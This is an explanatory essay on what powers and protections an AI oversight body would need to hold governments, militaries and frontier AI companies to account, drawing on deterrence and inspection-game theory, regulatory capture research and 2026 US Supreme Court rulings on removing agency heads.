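# The power an AI oversight body would need to hold governments, militaries and technology companies to account

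## What an oversight body is and what powers it can hold

An AI oversight body is an organisation whose job is to check how others build or use artificial intelligence, whether or not it can compel them to change anything. Those it checks include government departments, armed forces and the companies that make frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. These organisations can often weaken or obstruct the oversight body. A government may control its budget and appoint its head, a military can classify the evidence, and a large company can outspend it many times over. The practical question is which powers and protections would let the body hold them to account despite these advantages, and which political and bureaucratic obstacles stand in the way.

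*Regulation Inside Government* (Hood, James and colleagues, 1998), a study of how the British state regulates itself, defines that activity as standard-setting and monitoring by bodies at arm's length from those they oversee. This distance matters because a company's own safety team may run the same tests as an outside inspector, but its members work for the person whose decision they are judging.

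The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains a similar requirement. The European Union ratified it in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Each party must have at least one mechanism that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources, though the treaty does not list those powers. The Council of Europe's explanatory report calls for sufficient distance from the relevant people in the executive and the legislature, but it also allows oversight functions to be embedded within government bodies, even though this puts them closer than arm's length.

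### The main forms

A regulator, such as the European AI Office, applies a statute and can make decisions that bind those the statute covers. The Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. An evaluation institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is a public body that tests models but usually has no power to act on what it finds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to show the UK institute a model before release.

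An inspectorate sends people to sites such as factories, prisons or data centres and compares what they find with a standard. A legislative audit office, which auditors call a "supreme audit institution", examines how a government manages public money and how well its programmes perform. It usually publishes a report with recommendations. An international agency draws its authority from a treaty, and its inspectors enter a country on terms that the country has accepted. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear material, works this way.

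Third-party auditors are private organisations, separate from the developer, that check its conduct or its models. Several American legislatures have considered a licensed version, called the independent verification organisation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a separate body decide who gets the licence and be barred from doing evaluations itself.

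An oversight body's title is a poor guide to its powers. Some AI companies have offered outside evaluators a desk and an employee's access, citing bank supervision as the model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) objects that bank supervision also depends on three other things. The bank cannot stop the supervisor's pay after a disagreement, the supervisor can escalate through known steps from a question to a warning to an order, and the supervisor can ultimately act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator with a desk has none of these, even if free to publish, and Rosenbacke and colleagues call such an evaluator an auditor.

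### Six things a body may have

An oversight body needs information before it can check anything. An access power is a legal right to examine documents, premises or AI models, or to take testimony from staff. For example, *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the right to request documentation and information from companies that provide general-purpose models. The response to a refusal matters as much as the right to ask. In the procedure that Kalkar and colleagues propose, the evaluator records each request and the reason for it, a company that objects must offer an alternative, and an arbitration authority makes a final and binding decision. The evaluator discloses any remaining gaps, and "insufficient evidence" counts as a valid result, so that a company cannot improve its evaluation by withholding files.

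The strongest binding decision an oversight body can make is a stop order, which is an order to halt, withdraw or not begin the development, sale or use of a system. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" first, and if the provider then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues would tie stop orders to a short published list of actions: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment.

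A company's own promise is weaker than any of this, because the company can take it back. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026), by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, gives the example of Anthropic, which in February 2026 all but dropped a pledge not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, falls in between, because its rulings on single cases bind the company but its recommendations do not.

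An order also needs a penalty for disobeying it. For a company, that may be a fine, the loss of a licence or exclusion from public contracts. Fining a ministry makes less sense, since it mostly moves public money from one account to another. The nearest equivalents for a ministry are a court judgment, a public scandal or a parliament that refuses funds. Legislatures fund defence programmes, and Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that they tie their questions to the funding.

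An oversight body can also be protected from the parties it oversees. A director whom the minister can dismiss at will may think twice before signing an order against the ministry. Removal protection means that the head of a body can be dismissed only for stated causes, such as misconduct. A budget that the overseen party cannot cut gives the staff similar protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce the matter to who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. Meta's board passes about half of that test. Meta chose many of the first members and the board now recruits its own, but according to Just Security, Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it.

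Technical competence is harder to legislate for. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of frontier companies. Rittberger (2024), in *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, describes legislators who want an agency competent enough to solve problems but worry about keeping it under control.

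If an oversight body cannot give orders, the right to publish may be its only means of pressure, but it need not publish everything. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the licensing body, and also to a regulator or court if something needs correcting. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits. For defence systems, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the content of a decision record may be classified, but never its existence.

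### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is protection from outside control that the law itself provides, such as fixed terms and a separate budget. Public auditors have the most developed checklist, the Mexico Declaration of 2007. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint study by an organisation of mostly wealthy states and a body that supports public auditors, sets out its eight principles:

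- an effective legal framework, applied in practice
- security of tenure and legal immunity for the heads
- a broad mandate and full discretion in using it
- unrestricted access to information
- a right and a duty to report
- freedom to decide what reports contain and when they appear
- effective follow-up of recommendations
- financial and administrative autonomy, with adequate resources

Almost nothing in the list is peculiar to money, and an AI body could borrow most of it.

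Actual independence is how far a body in practice decides against the wishes of those it oversees. It can be less or greater than the law provides. OECD/IDI attribute the difference to unwritten norms, expectations and habits in the use of power. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same problem in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, their scoring system for national AI rules. It can give a high score to a carefully drafted law that nobody enforces properly and a low score to an institution that works well without detailed published rules.

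One reason for a shortfall is capture, in which an overseer's decisions come to favour those it oversees. Shared careers, shared friends and a shared view of which risks are serious can be enough to cause it, even without a bribe. A regulator cannot protect itself by refusing to meet anyone. OECD's *Creating a Culture of Independence* compares regulators to referees, who must be impartial, but adds that they need to deal with the people who may put pressure on them.

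Actual independence is also hard to measure. A body that never issues a stop order may be timid, or it may oversee careful companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that frequent stops may indicate either vigilance or weak control earlier in the process. They would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was necessary.

An oversight body can be too independent. A stop order can make a company lose years of work or take a useful tool away from soldiers, and the people who issue it can be wrong, so they need to answer to someone. Busuioc's *Accountability, Control and Independence* distinguishes accountability from control. A minister who can demand reasons after a decision holds the body to account, but one who can phone during the inquiry and settle its outcome controls it. The OECD's indicators also measure independence and accountability separately, according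 to The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators*, so a regulator can do well on both.

The usual tools of accountability are published reasons, a right of appeal and open accounts. Rosenbacke and colleagues add a record of the supervisor's decisions *not* to act, which outsiders could review. They admit that this only moves the problem up a level, because every checker needs another checker.

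### How the overseen resist

Governments have the most ways to influence an oversight body, because they propose the laws that govern it. They can narrow its mandate, cut its budget, release the money late, leave the top post empty or give it to a friend. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* lists finance, leadership, staff behaviour and links to the political cycle as entry points for undue influence. Much of this looks like ordinary administration, and some of it is, so a budget cut during a general round of cuts does not prove that the government meant to weaken the body.

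Militaries can classify the evidence and claim urgency. Often they don't need to do either, because a national-security exemption puts military, defence or intelligence uses outside a law's reach. The Council of Europe convention contains two such exemptions. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it doesn't cover national defence matters at all. Some secrets and emergencies are real, so an overseer cannot dismiss these claims out of hand. But the people making a claim usually hold the evidence that would show whether it is honest.

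Companies hold the expertise and the records. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. Companies also lobby. The OECD's *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking* (2025) distinguishes legitimate engagement, which benefits policymakers, from undue influence, but says the two are hard to tell apart. A company can also withhold its products from a country whose rules it dislikes, a threat that is strongest where the government relies on those products for its own work.

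### A request for test records

In this invented case, a parliament creates an AI oversight body called the Office. A company sells the defence ministry a model that sorts drone footage and flags vehicles for an analyst. A newspaper reports that the model mistakes ambulances for army trucks at dusk. The Office writes to the company and asks for test records showing which tests it ran, on which version, what the model got wrong and who approved the sale.

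The company's lawyers first challenge the Office's mandate, pointing out that its founding law has a national-security exemption and that this is a defence product. The Office answers that the same model, with small changes, also monitors traffic for a dozen cities. The request may fail at this point, depending on how the exemption is worded. If it covers only military uses, the Office can obtain the tests of the civilian version but not those of the ministry's version. If it covers any system that a military buys, a single defence contract exempts the whole product.

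Suppose the mandate holds, but the ministry classifies the records. The Office has two employees with security clearance, and the ministry grants clearances. Or suppose the ministry says that the company has the files, while the company says that its contract forbids disclosure without the ministry's consent. The ministry's reply is plausible. Kalkar and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm, failed to give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely data. An arbitrator with clearance could break the deadlock. And if secrecy covered only the content of records, the Office would at least learn that a record exists, who made the decision and whether anyone had challenged it.

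The Office then receives several million lines of files but lacks the expertise to assess them, because nobody there has ever trained such a model. The dusk footage may be missing or filed under another label, and it takes experience to tell which. The company offers to send engineers. They are friendly and truthful, but their explanations of the tests the company ran don't help the Office find the ones it skipped. The Office could hire a specialist, but most candidates have worked for this company or want to work there.

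Suppose the Office still discovers that nobody tested the model at dusk. If it can only make recommendations, the ministry can ignore them and leave the system running. If it can issue a stop order, the ministry may object that troops are in the field, and the company may go to court. The order's effect then depends largely on whether the system stays on while the judges deliberate. It also matters whom the order binds. An order against the company alone would stop further sales but let the ministry keep using the copy it already had.

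Even if the Office wins all of this, it might not survive. Its next budget may be a third smaller, its director's term may not be renewed, or the government may add half a sentence to the exemption. The company may tell ministers that it is thinking of launching its next model elsewhere. None of this disobeys the order, but the next director, knowing what happened to the last one, may decide not to send such a letter at all, in which case there will be no refusal to report.

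## Theory: when inspection and punishment change behaviour

By the time an oversight body asks for test records, the company has already decided whether to run the tests. The body achieves more if it influences that earlier decision, because that prevents the violation. Economists and political scientists have several theories of when oversight has this effect. The simplest considers only what a violator gains, what it loses if caught, and how likely it is to be caught.

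### Becker's model of deterrence

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect more from the offence than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence (including the monetary value of any satisfaction), and f is the monetary equivalent of the punishment. U is the offender's utility function, which gives the value the offender attaches to each amount of money. The offender ends up with Y − f if convicted and Y if not.

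A risk-neutral offender values a gamble at its average payoff, so the formula reduces to Y − pf. If g is the extra gain from offending rather than obeying, the law deters this offender only if pf is larger than g, which means p must be larger than g/f.

For an offender who is indifferent to risk, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of conviction. Becker worked out that the severity of punishment has a greater effect than its certainty on offenders who dislike risk, and that judges, who tend to believe the opposite, are right only if offenders like risk.

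Becker did not assume that offenders have perfect knowledge, but they need some estimate of p, the probability of conviction. A company can read the size of a fine in the statute, but it has no past cases from which to estimate its chance of conviction by a body that has never brought one. If it guesses too low, it will break the rule even though the true probability would have deterred it.

### A company with a billion dollars to gain

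Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of $40 billion can gain $1 billion by releasing a model before finishing the required tests. The fine is 3% of turnover, the ceiling that the EU's AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models, which comes to $1.2 billion. If the company keeps the gain even when it is fined, the fine will deter it only if the chance of detection exceeds 1/1.2, or about 83%.

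If a stop order takes away the whole gain, a company that the body catches loses $2.2 billion compared with one that gets away with it, and the threshold falls to 1/2.2, or 45%. The order has to come early, because if the company has already earned half of the gain and keeps it, the threshold is 1/1.7, or 59%.

The body must also still have its powers and budget when a penalty is due. If the chance of that is 50%, the required detection rate doubles, to 91% with the stop order and an impossible 167% without it.

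This gives the company a second way to make the violation profitable, besides hiding it. At a detection rate of 60%, with a stop order and a body that is certain to survive, breaking the rule loses $320 million on average, so the company complies. If the body has only a 50% chance of surviving, breaking the rule earns $340 million on average. A company that cared only about money would therefore pay up to $340 million to reduce the body's chance of survival to 50%.

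One American bill would set fines by the day. At $250,000 a day, a year's fines come to about $91 million. A daily fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the violation earns per day, and a company that gains $1 billion a year from a violation earns about $2.7 million a day. One year's gain would cover almost eleven years of fines. The penalty would be much more serious for a small developer with $50 million a year to gain, because the fines would exceed the gain.

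| What the company loses if the body catches it | Detection rate needed if the body is sure to survive | Detection rate needed at even odds of survival |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion fine | 83% | impossible |
| $1.2 billion fine and the gain | 45% | 91% |
| One year of daily fines ($91 million) | impossible | impossible |
| One year of daily fines and the gain | 92% | impossible |

Ordinary audits may not reach these rates. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls and notices a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three yearly audits, if the audits are independent. Three audits would be enough where a stop order takes away the gain, although the company may have earned much of it by the third. Even an auditor who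 checked all 20 controls would find the fault only 80% of the time, short of the 83% needed without the order. The same work recommends improving detection within each audit, through automated checks and a focus on the riskiest controls, rather than adding auditors. An AI oversight body would need a strong access power to do either.

### The inspector chooses too

Becker's formula takes the probability of conviction as given. But inspectors decide how often to look based on what they expect to find. Game theorists model this as the inspection game. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) set out the standard version in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. Besides g and f, it includes k, the cost of an inspection, and r, the inspector's reward for catching a violation. In this version, the fine exceeds the gain and the reward exceeds the cost.

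| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Company violates | company g − f, inspector r − k | company g, inspector 0 |
| Company complies | company 0, inspector −k | company 0, inspector 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the company always complies, the inspector saves money by not inspecting. The company then starts to violate, the inspector returns, and the company complies again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching. If the company violates at rate x, an inspection earns xr − k on average, which is zero when x = k/r. If the inspector inspects at rate y, a violation earns g − yf on average, which is zero when y = g/f.

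The violation rate does not depend on the size of the fine. Suppose an inspection costs the body $2 million and one that catches a violation is worth $10 million to it. Companies then violate 20% of the time, and with the $1.2 billion fine the body inspects 83% of the time. If parliament doubles the fine, the body inspects only 42% of the time and companies still violate 20% of the time. To reduce violations, parliament would have to make inspections cheaper or increase the body's reward for catching a violation.

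A power of access reduces the money and effort an inspection takes. The reward for catching a violation is what the director and staff gain from it, such as reputation, a larger budget or job satisfaction. If the director risks dismissal for catching a ministry, the reward may be too small to justify inspecting. The body's best strategy is then never to inspect, so the ministry's best strategy is always to violate the rules, however severe the penalty on paper.

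*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which models users, developers and regulators, also treats regulators as needing an incentive to enforce rules. It mentions funding them through a tax on AI sales, or raising their budgets as more people use AI. Either would pay for inspections but also give the regulator a financial interest in sales.

People don't play the game quite as the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play it for money at the University of Leipzig. Some could steal from one another, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft earned the thief 5 points, and the fine was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In theory, the higher fine should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Instead, theft fell, and inspections fell by less than predicted.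 Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because their strategic reasoning is limited.

A frontier company has lawyers who may study the same regulator for years, so it may behave more as the theory predicts than a participant in a lab experiment with a few euros at stake. It may also be less rational in other ways, for instance if its managers fear a competitor more than a fine two years away. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which designs such rules mathematically, acknowledges that they assume rational providers and don't physically prevent anyone from releasing a model. Field trials of audits are a better guide to how real firms react.

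Ishikawa and Fontanari instead simulated groups of players who copy more successful peers. High fines often eliminated violations, as did fines barely above the gain from violating, while fines in between worked worst. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the fine made no difference. If violations were rare at the start, inspecting wasn't worthwhile, so inspectors stopped and eventually everyone violated. The simulation fits traffic police better than a single AI oversight body, which has no peers to copy, but a new AI body could also treat a first year with few violations as a reason to stop inspecting.

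### Making the threat credible

If inspections deter everyone, they find nothing, and a finance ministry may ask why it pays for them. Companies can foresee this too. The inspector can solve the problem by committing in advance to a rate of inspection and keeping to it even when every visit looks like a waste. *Inspection games*, a survey of the field by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), calls this leadership.

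*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the idea to an arms-control treaty. A state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one, so it complies if the chance of detection is above d/(b + d). If d is 1 and b is 1.2, this threshold is 45%, the same as for the stop order. But real inspections also cause false alarms, and full compliance is then no longer an equilibrium if inspectors can choose not to inspect. Inspectors can restore it by always inspecting and credibly announcing how many false alarms they will accept in order to catch more violations.

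Inspectors should announce how often they will inspect, but not when. Avenhaus recounts that Munich's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised them before they could check anyone.

A government that doesn't trust itself to keep a promise to inspect can delegate the job. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites earlier research in which someone who cannot commit to inspecting restores the commitment by hiring a supervisor who is rewarded separately. A minister who has promised strict enforcement may back down if the violator supplies the army or is about to build a data centre in a marginal constituency. A director with a fixed term and a separate budget has less reason to do so. This is the main theoretical argument for formal independence, and it implies that protecting the director from removal matters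 most where ministers have most to lose from enforcement. But the supervisor may collude with the company.

Parliament also has to know whether the supervisor is working. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that sees how many offenders its agent catches but not how hard the agent looks. The agent may catch few offenders because strict monitoring has deterred them or because lax monitoring has missed them. If both produce the same number, an agent who dislikes the work chooses lax monitoring. A higher penalty can then *reduce* deterrence, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring the authority can get from the agent. If the agent strongly wants to reduce crime, the authority has the opposite problem and can get only intensive monitoring. A parliament that judged an AI body by the number of companies it caught would face the same difficulty, so it would do better to check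 the inspections themselves.

### Violations that are hard to recognise

Two competent engineers may disagree about whether a company tested a model adequately, so an oversight body may be unsure whether the company broke the rules. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants acting as judges saw only an unreliable signal of guilt. They were less likely to punish when the signal was poor and the fine was high, and they minded punishing an innocent person far more than letting a guilty one go. A legislature that raises a fine may therefore lower the chance that anyone imposes it.

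False alarms also make compliance less attractive. Suppose the AI body wrongly accuses one in five compliant companies, and each accusation costs $1 billion in delay and lost sales. By Avenhaus's formula, the detection rate needed to deter the company in the earlier stop-order example then rises from 45% to 55%. The body can limit both problems if the law gives companies duties that are easy to check, such as keeping test records or giving notice before a large training run. But a company can fulfil all of these duties and still release a dangerous model.

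The models also have a single inspector who finds and punishes the violation. In practice, an evaluation institute may find it, a regulator may act on it, and a court may uphold the decision. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 51% of the time, just above the 45% threshold. If the decision also has only a 50% chance of surviving politically, the overall success rate falls to 26%.

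### Governments and armies

A fine on a ministry mostly moves public money between accounts, and the officials who made the decision usually lose nothing. In Becker's model, the punishment f is close to zero for them, so the fine doesn't deter them even when detection is certain. An army that believes a system will save its soldiers' lives may not weigh those lives against a fine.

Someone must also enforce the fine. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) describes the power to coerce as the one resource that a state does not share with even its mightiest citizens. An oversight body borrows this power when it fines a company. To fine a ministry, it needs another part of the same state to use the power on its behalf.

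Parliament can refuse to fund a system. Like a stop order, this takes away the ministry's gain, but members have to know what they are paying for. If the ministry must get approval before using a system, it has to produce the evidence before it gains anything, and inspectors only need to search for systems that nobody submitted. This rule is weakest where it allows exceptions for emergencies. Courts can order officials to stop if someone has the right to sue and the judges are allowed to see the evidence.

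Disclosure affects the minister's career rather than the ministry's budget. It has little effect if voters approve of what the ministry did, and none if the facts stay classified. Allies can attach conditions to the weapons, data or intelligence they supply. This is the only one of these measures that the government doesn't control, but allies use it for their own purposes and may want the system in service as much as the army does.

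States that check each other have no parliament or court above them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between two countries to restrain their AI development. If others could still catch a country's secret advance within 12 months, a 32% chance of detection in that time is enough to make cheating no better than cooperation. But a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. To reduce this to 10%, inspectors would need to make findings at about six times the rate. Countries may refuse to join if verification costs too much, according to the same paper. A detection rate that deters cheating is good enough when a country can repair the damage from a violation, but requiring approval in advance is safer when it cannot.

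### When the overseer serves the overseen

All these models assume that the inspector's rewards come from catching violations. Stigler believed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry", which benefits most from it. Voters would reject many such rules in a direct and informed vote, but holding one on every issue would cost too much, so they leave the decisions to representatives with wide discretion. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line to start since its creation in 1938.

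The theory predicts that the largest AI developers will support a licence if smaller rivals cannot afford to meet its requirements. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes technology companies that promote their own internal practices as standards, knowing that competitors will struggle to comply. It considers AI regulation especially prone to capture because innovation is fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the danger of capture as an argument against a central government regulator.

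Stigler's rule is too sweeping, as an essay in ProMarket also argues, and researchers have often applied it on thin evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for three things before anyone diagnoses capture:

- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action by the industry, with intent, that plausibly caused a good part of the shift

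A rule that benefits the industry is not enough to prove capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the commission that regulated railways, because it would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it is evidence only of what one interested observer predicted.

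They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. The objection to a central AI regulator holds only if capture is strong, and the case studies in their book mostly found industry influence that was real but limited.

Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out, but Carpenter and Moss think much of the recent danger comes from what they call corrosive capture, in which industry pressure weakens rules or their enforcement. An industry can cause this by threatening a regulator with legal or political retaliation, which has the same effect as lower odds of survival in the earlier calculation. A captured AI body may therefore just look inactive. Outsiders could meet the test of intent only if the body keeps records of its meetings with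 companies and its reasons for not acting.

### Patrols and alarms

Outsiders can do some of the watching. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress monitors government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With a "fire alarm", it enables citizens and interest groups to watch the agency and responds when they complain. In their theory, Congress prefers fire alarms because patrols are expensive and mostly find nothing of interest to voters. But Congress also does a good deal of oversight that no complaint prompted.

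Alarms take resources too. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the article, outsiders need access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court, and help in acting together. People wrongly denied a benefit by an algorithm can meet these conditions, at least if someone tells them an algorithm was involved. A company whose rival has skipped a required test has the motive and the means to complain.

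People outside a company are unlikely to notice a dangerous ability in a model it hasn't released. The people a military system targets may be abroad, with no access to the courts of the country that uses it, and classification hides the system from everyone else. The theory predicts that legislatures will rely on alarms in these areas too, because they are cheap, and fund too few patrols. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* describes a study in which Elaine Kamarck similarly found that Congress in general still reacts to scandals but is less and less willing to look for problems in advance. She proposed a new office to give early warnings.

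Even one alarm can greatly raise the odds of detection. If the yearly audit finds a violation 32% of the time, and an employee independently reports it 25% of the time, the combined chance of detection is 49%. That is enough to deter the company in the earlier case if a stop order would take its gain away. In a classified programme, only people with a security clearance could raise the alarm, and they would need a lawful way to tell the oversight body what they know.

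## Court rulings and statutes: who can dismiss an overseer and what it may not see

A director with a fixed term can carry out promised inspections that a minister would be tempted to cancel, but only if the minister cannot dismiss the director for doing so. In the United States, where several leading frontier AI companies are based, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended protection from such dismissal at one federal regulator and probably at most others.

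### The dismissal of a trade commissioner

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer-protection and competition law. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and a 1914 statute allowed the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the failings listed in the statute.

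Slaughter sued and won in the lower court, because the law seemed settled. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court had ruled that President Roosevelt unlawfully dismissed an earlier FTC commissioner. It reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial rather than executive. Congress then created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president. Anyone else who exercises it does so on the president's behalf, so the president must be free to dismiss them. An agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. The FTC does this when it makes binding rules, when it decides cases itself and issues orders backed by penalties, and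 when it sues companies.

A stop order, a fine or the withdrawal of an AI developer's licence would fit the same description. An American AI regulator can therefore have strong powers or protection from removal, but apparently not both. If Congress granted both, a court would probably strike down the protection and leave the powers, as the Supreme Court did with two earlier agencies. The president would then control a regulator that Congress had meant to be independent.

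Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, worried about this in a separate opinion. Congress gave the agencies power to write rules and judge disputes as well as to enforce the law, perhaps only because it thought the president would not control them. A company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but not a coordinated effort by several. Congress granted these powers by simple majority and could vote to take them back, but the president would probably veto the bill, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses.

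Gorsuch wants judges to solve the problem by limiting what Congress can delegate to agencies. Just Security's *Justice Gorsuch’s Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress* objects that this would move power from elected legislators to the Court. Such limits would also endanger a new AI regulator. Judges already require clear authority from Congress when an agency claims an extraordinary power, so a law that only required a regulator to prevent "unacceptable risks" might not support an order to stop a training run. A law that specifically authorized the order and set the conditions for issuing it would be safer.

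### Does independence weaken accountability?

The majority in *Slaughter* argued that if the president is in charge of every agency, voters know whom to blame and vote out when one performs badly. It said voters have no one to remove when the agency performing badly is a commission whose members are protected from dismissal. Roberts added that such a commission is still subject to politics, because it tends to become more subservient to Congress.

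Justice Sotomayor, in a dissent that Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, replied that stability and impartial administration matter as well as accountability to the president, and that officials who fear dismissal may become compliant. Presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC, whose priorities changed with each administration. They chose its chair, could influence its policies through the budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job.

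She also pointed out that other safeguards depend on protection from removal. Many agencies must have members from both parties, but that rule achieves little if the president can dismiss everyone from the other party, as happened at the FTC. A president could also dismiss every member of a commission except its chair.

The majority's argument works best for choices that voters can see, such as how strictly to regulate chatbots for children. It is much weaker for a body that oversees the president's own departments. Voters cannot blame a president for a fault in a classified targeting system if they never hear of it, and the president can dismiss the officials who might tell them. In Busuioc's terms, the Court's remedy for a lack of accountability is control, which includes the power to end an inquiry. The FTC mainly polices businesses, so the majority did not have to address oversight of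 the president's own departments.

Presidential control has some advantages for the quality of rules. In The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion*, Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, welcomes the ruling's support for a 2025 executive order. The order makes independent agencies submit significant rules to that office, with a cost-benefit analysis, before publishing them. Dudley expects better-reasoned rules, because independent agencies' analysis has tended to be less thorough. But she accepts that policy may swing more widely from one president to the next. An AI company that expects a reversal in two years has less reason to build a testing programme now. The review also lets the White House hold back a rule before the public has seen it.

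Gorsuch mentions in a footnote that the statute for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, never protected its commissioners from removal by the president. Presidents and courts acted for decades as if it did. This made the commission more independent in practice than in law, but only for as long as presidents kept acting that way.

### The Federal Reserve exception

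In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day, the Supreme Court kept removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook after a housing official accused her of having committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history. The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. It has not decided whether the allegation, if true, would justify dismissal, and the president may try again after giving her a chance to respond.

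The majority based the exception on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and left most or all of their directors answerable to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin such a bank's credit. The majority held that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition.

Hamilton's argument could also be made for an AI body, since a finding that a model is safe is worth little if people suspect that the president ordered it. Sotomayor asked in her dissent why the principle should cover only agencies that influence monetary policy, and Justice Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so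 far. It suggests that the Court may look for precedents from the founding era when it judges other agencies. An AI regulator has no obvious precedent from the 1790s, so it is unlikely to fit the exception.

Congress probably cannot get round this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. The majority in *Cook* said in a footnote that it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve more regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. The Federal Reserve could presumably still examine how banks use AI under its existing powers, but that would cover few of the risks of frontier models.

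The ruling is more useful as a guide to writing removal protection where a constitution allows it, for instance in an American state. The Court held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Judges may keep an official in post during the lawsuit, which matters because a dismissal can end a director's inquiry years before the court rules. The cause must also be serious enough to suggest unfitness for the job. Otherwise any past mistake could serve as a pretext for dismissal, and governors would have this in mind when they voted. In American federal law, a fixed term alone limits how long an official can stay but does not prevent an earlier dismissal.

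### Exemptions for military and intelligence uses

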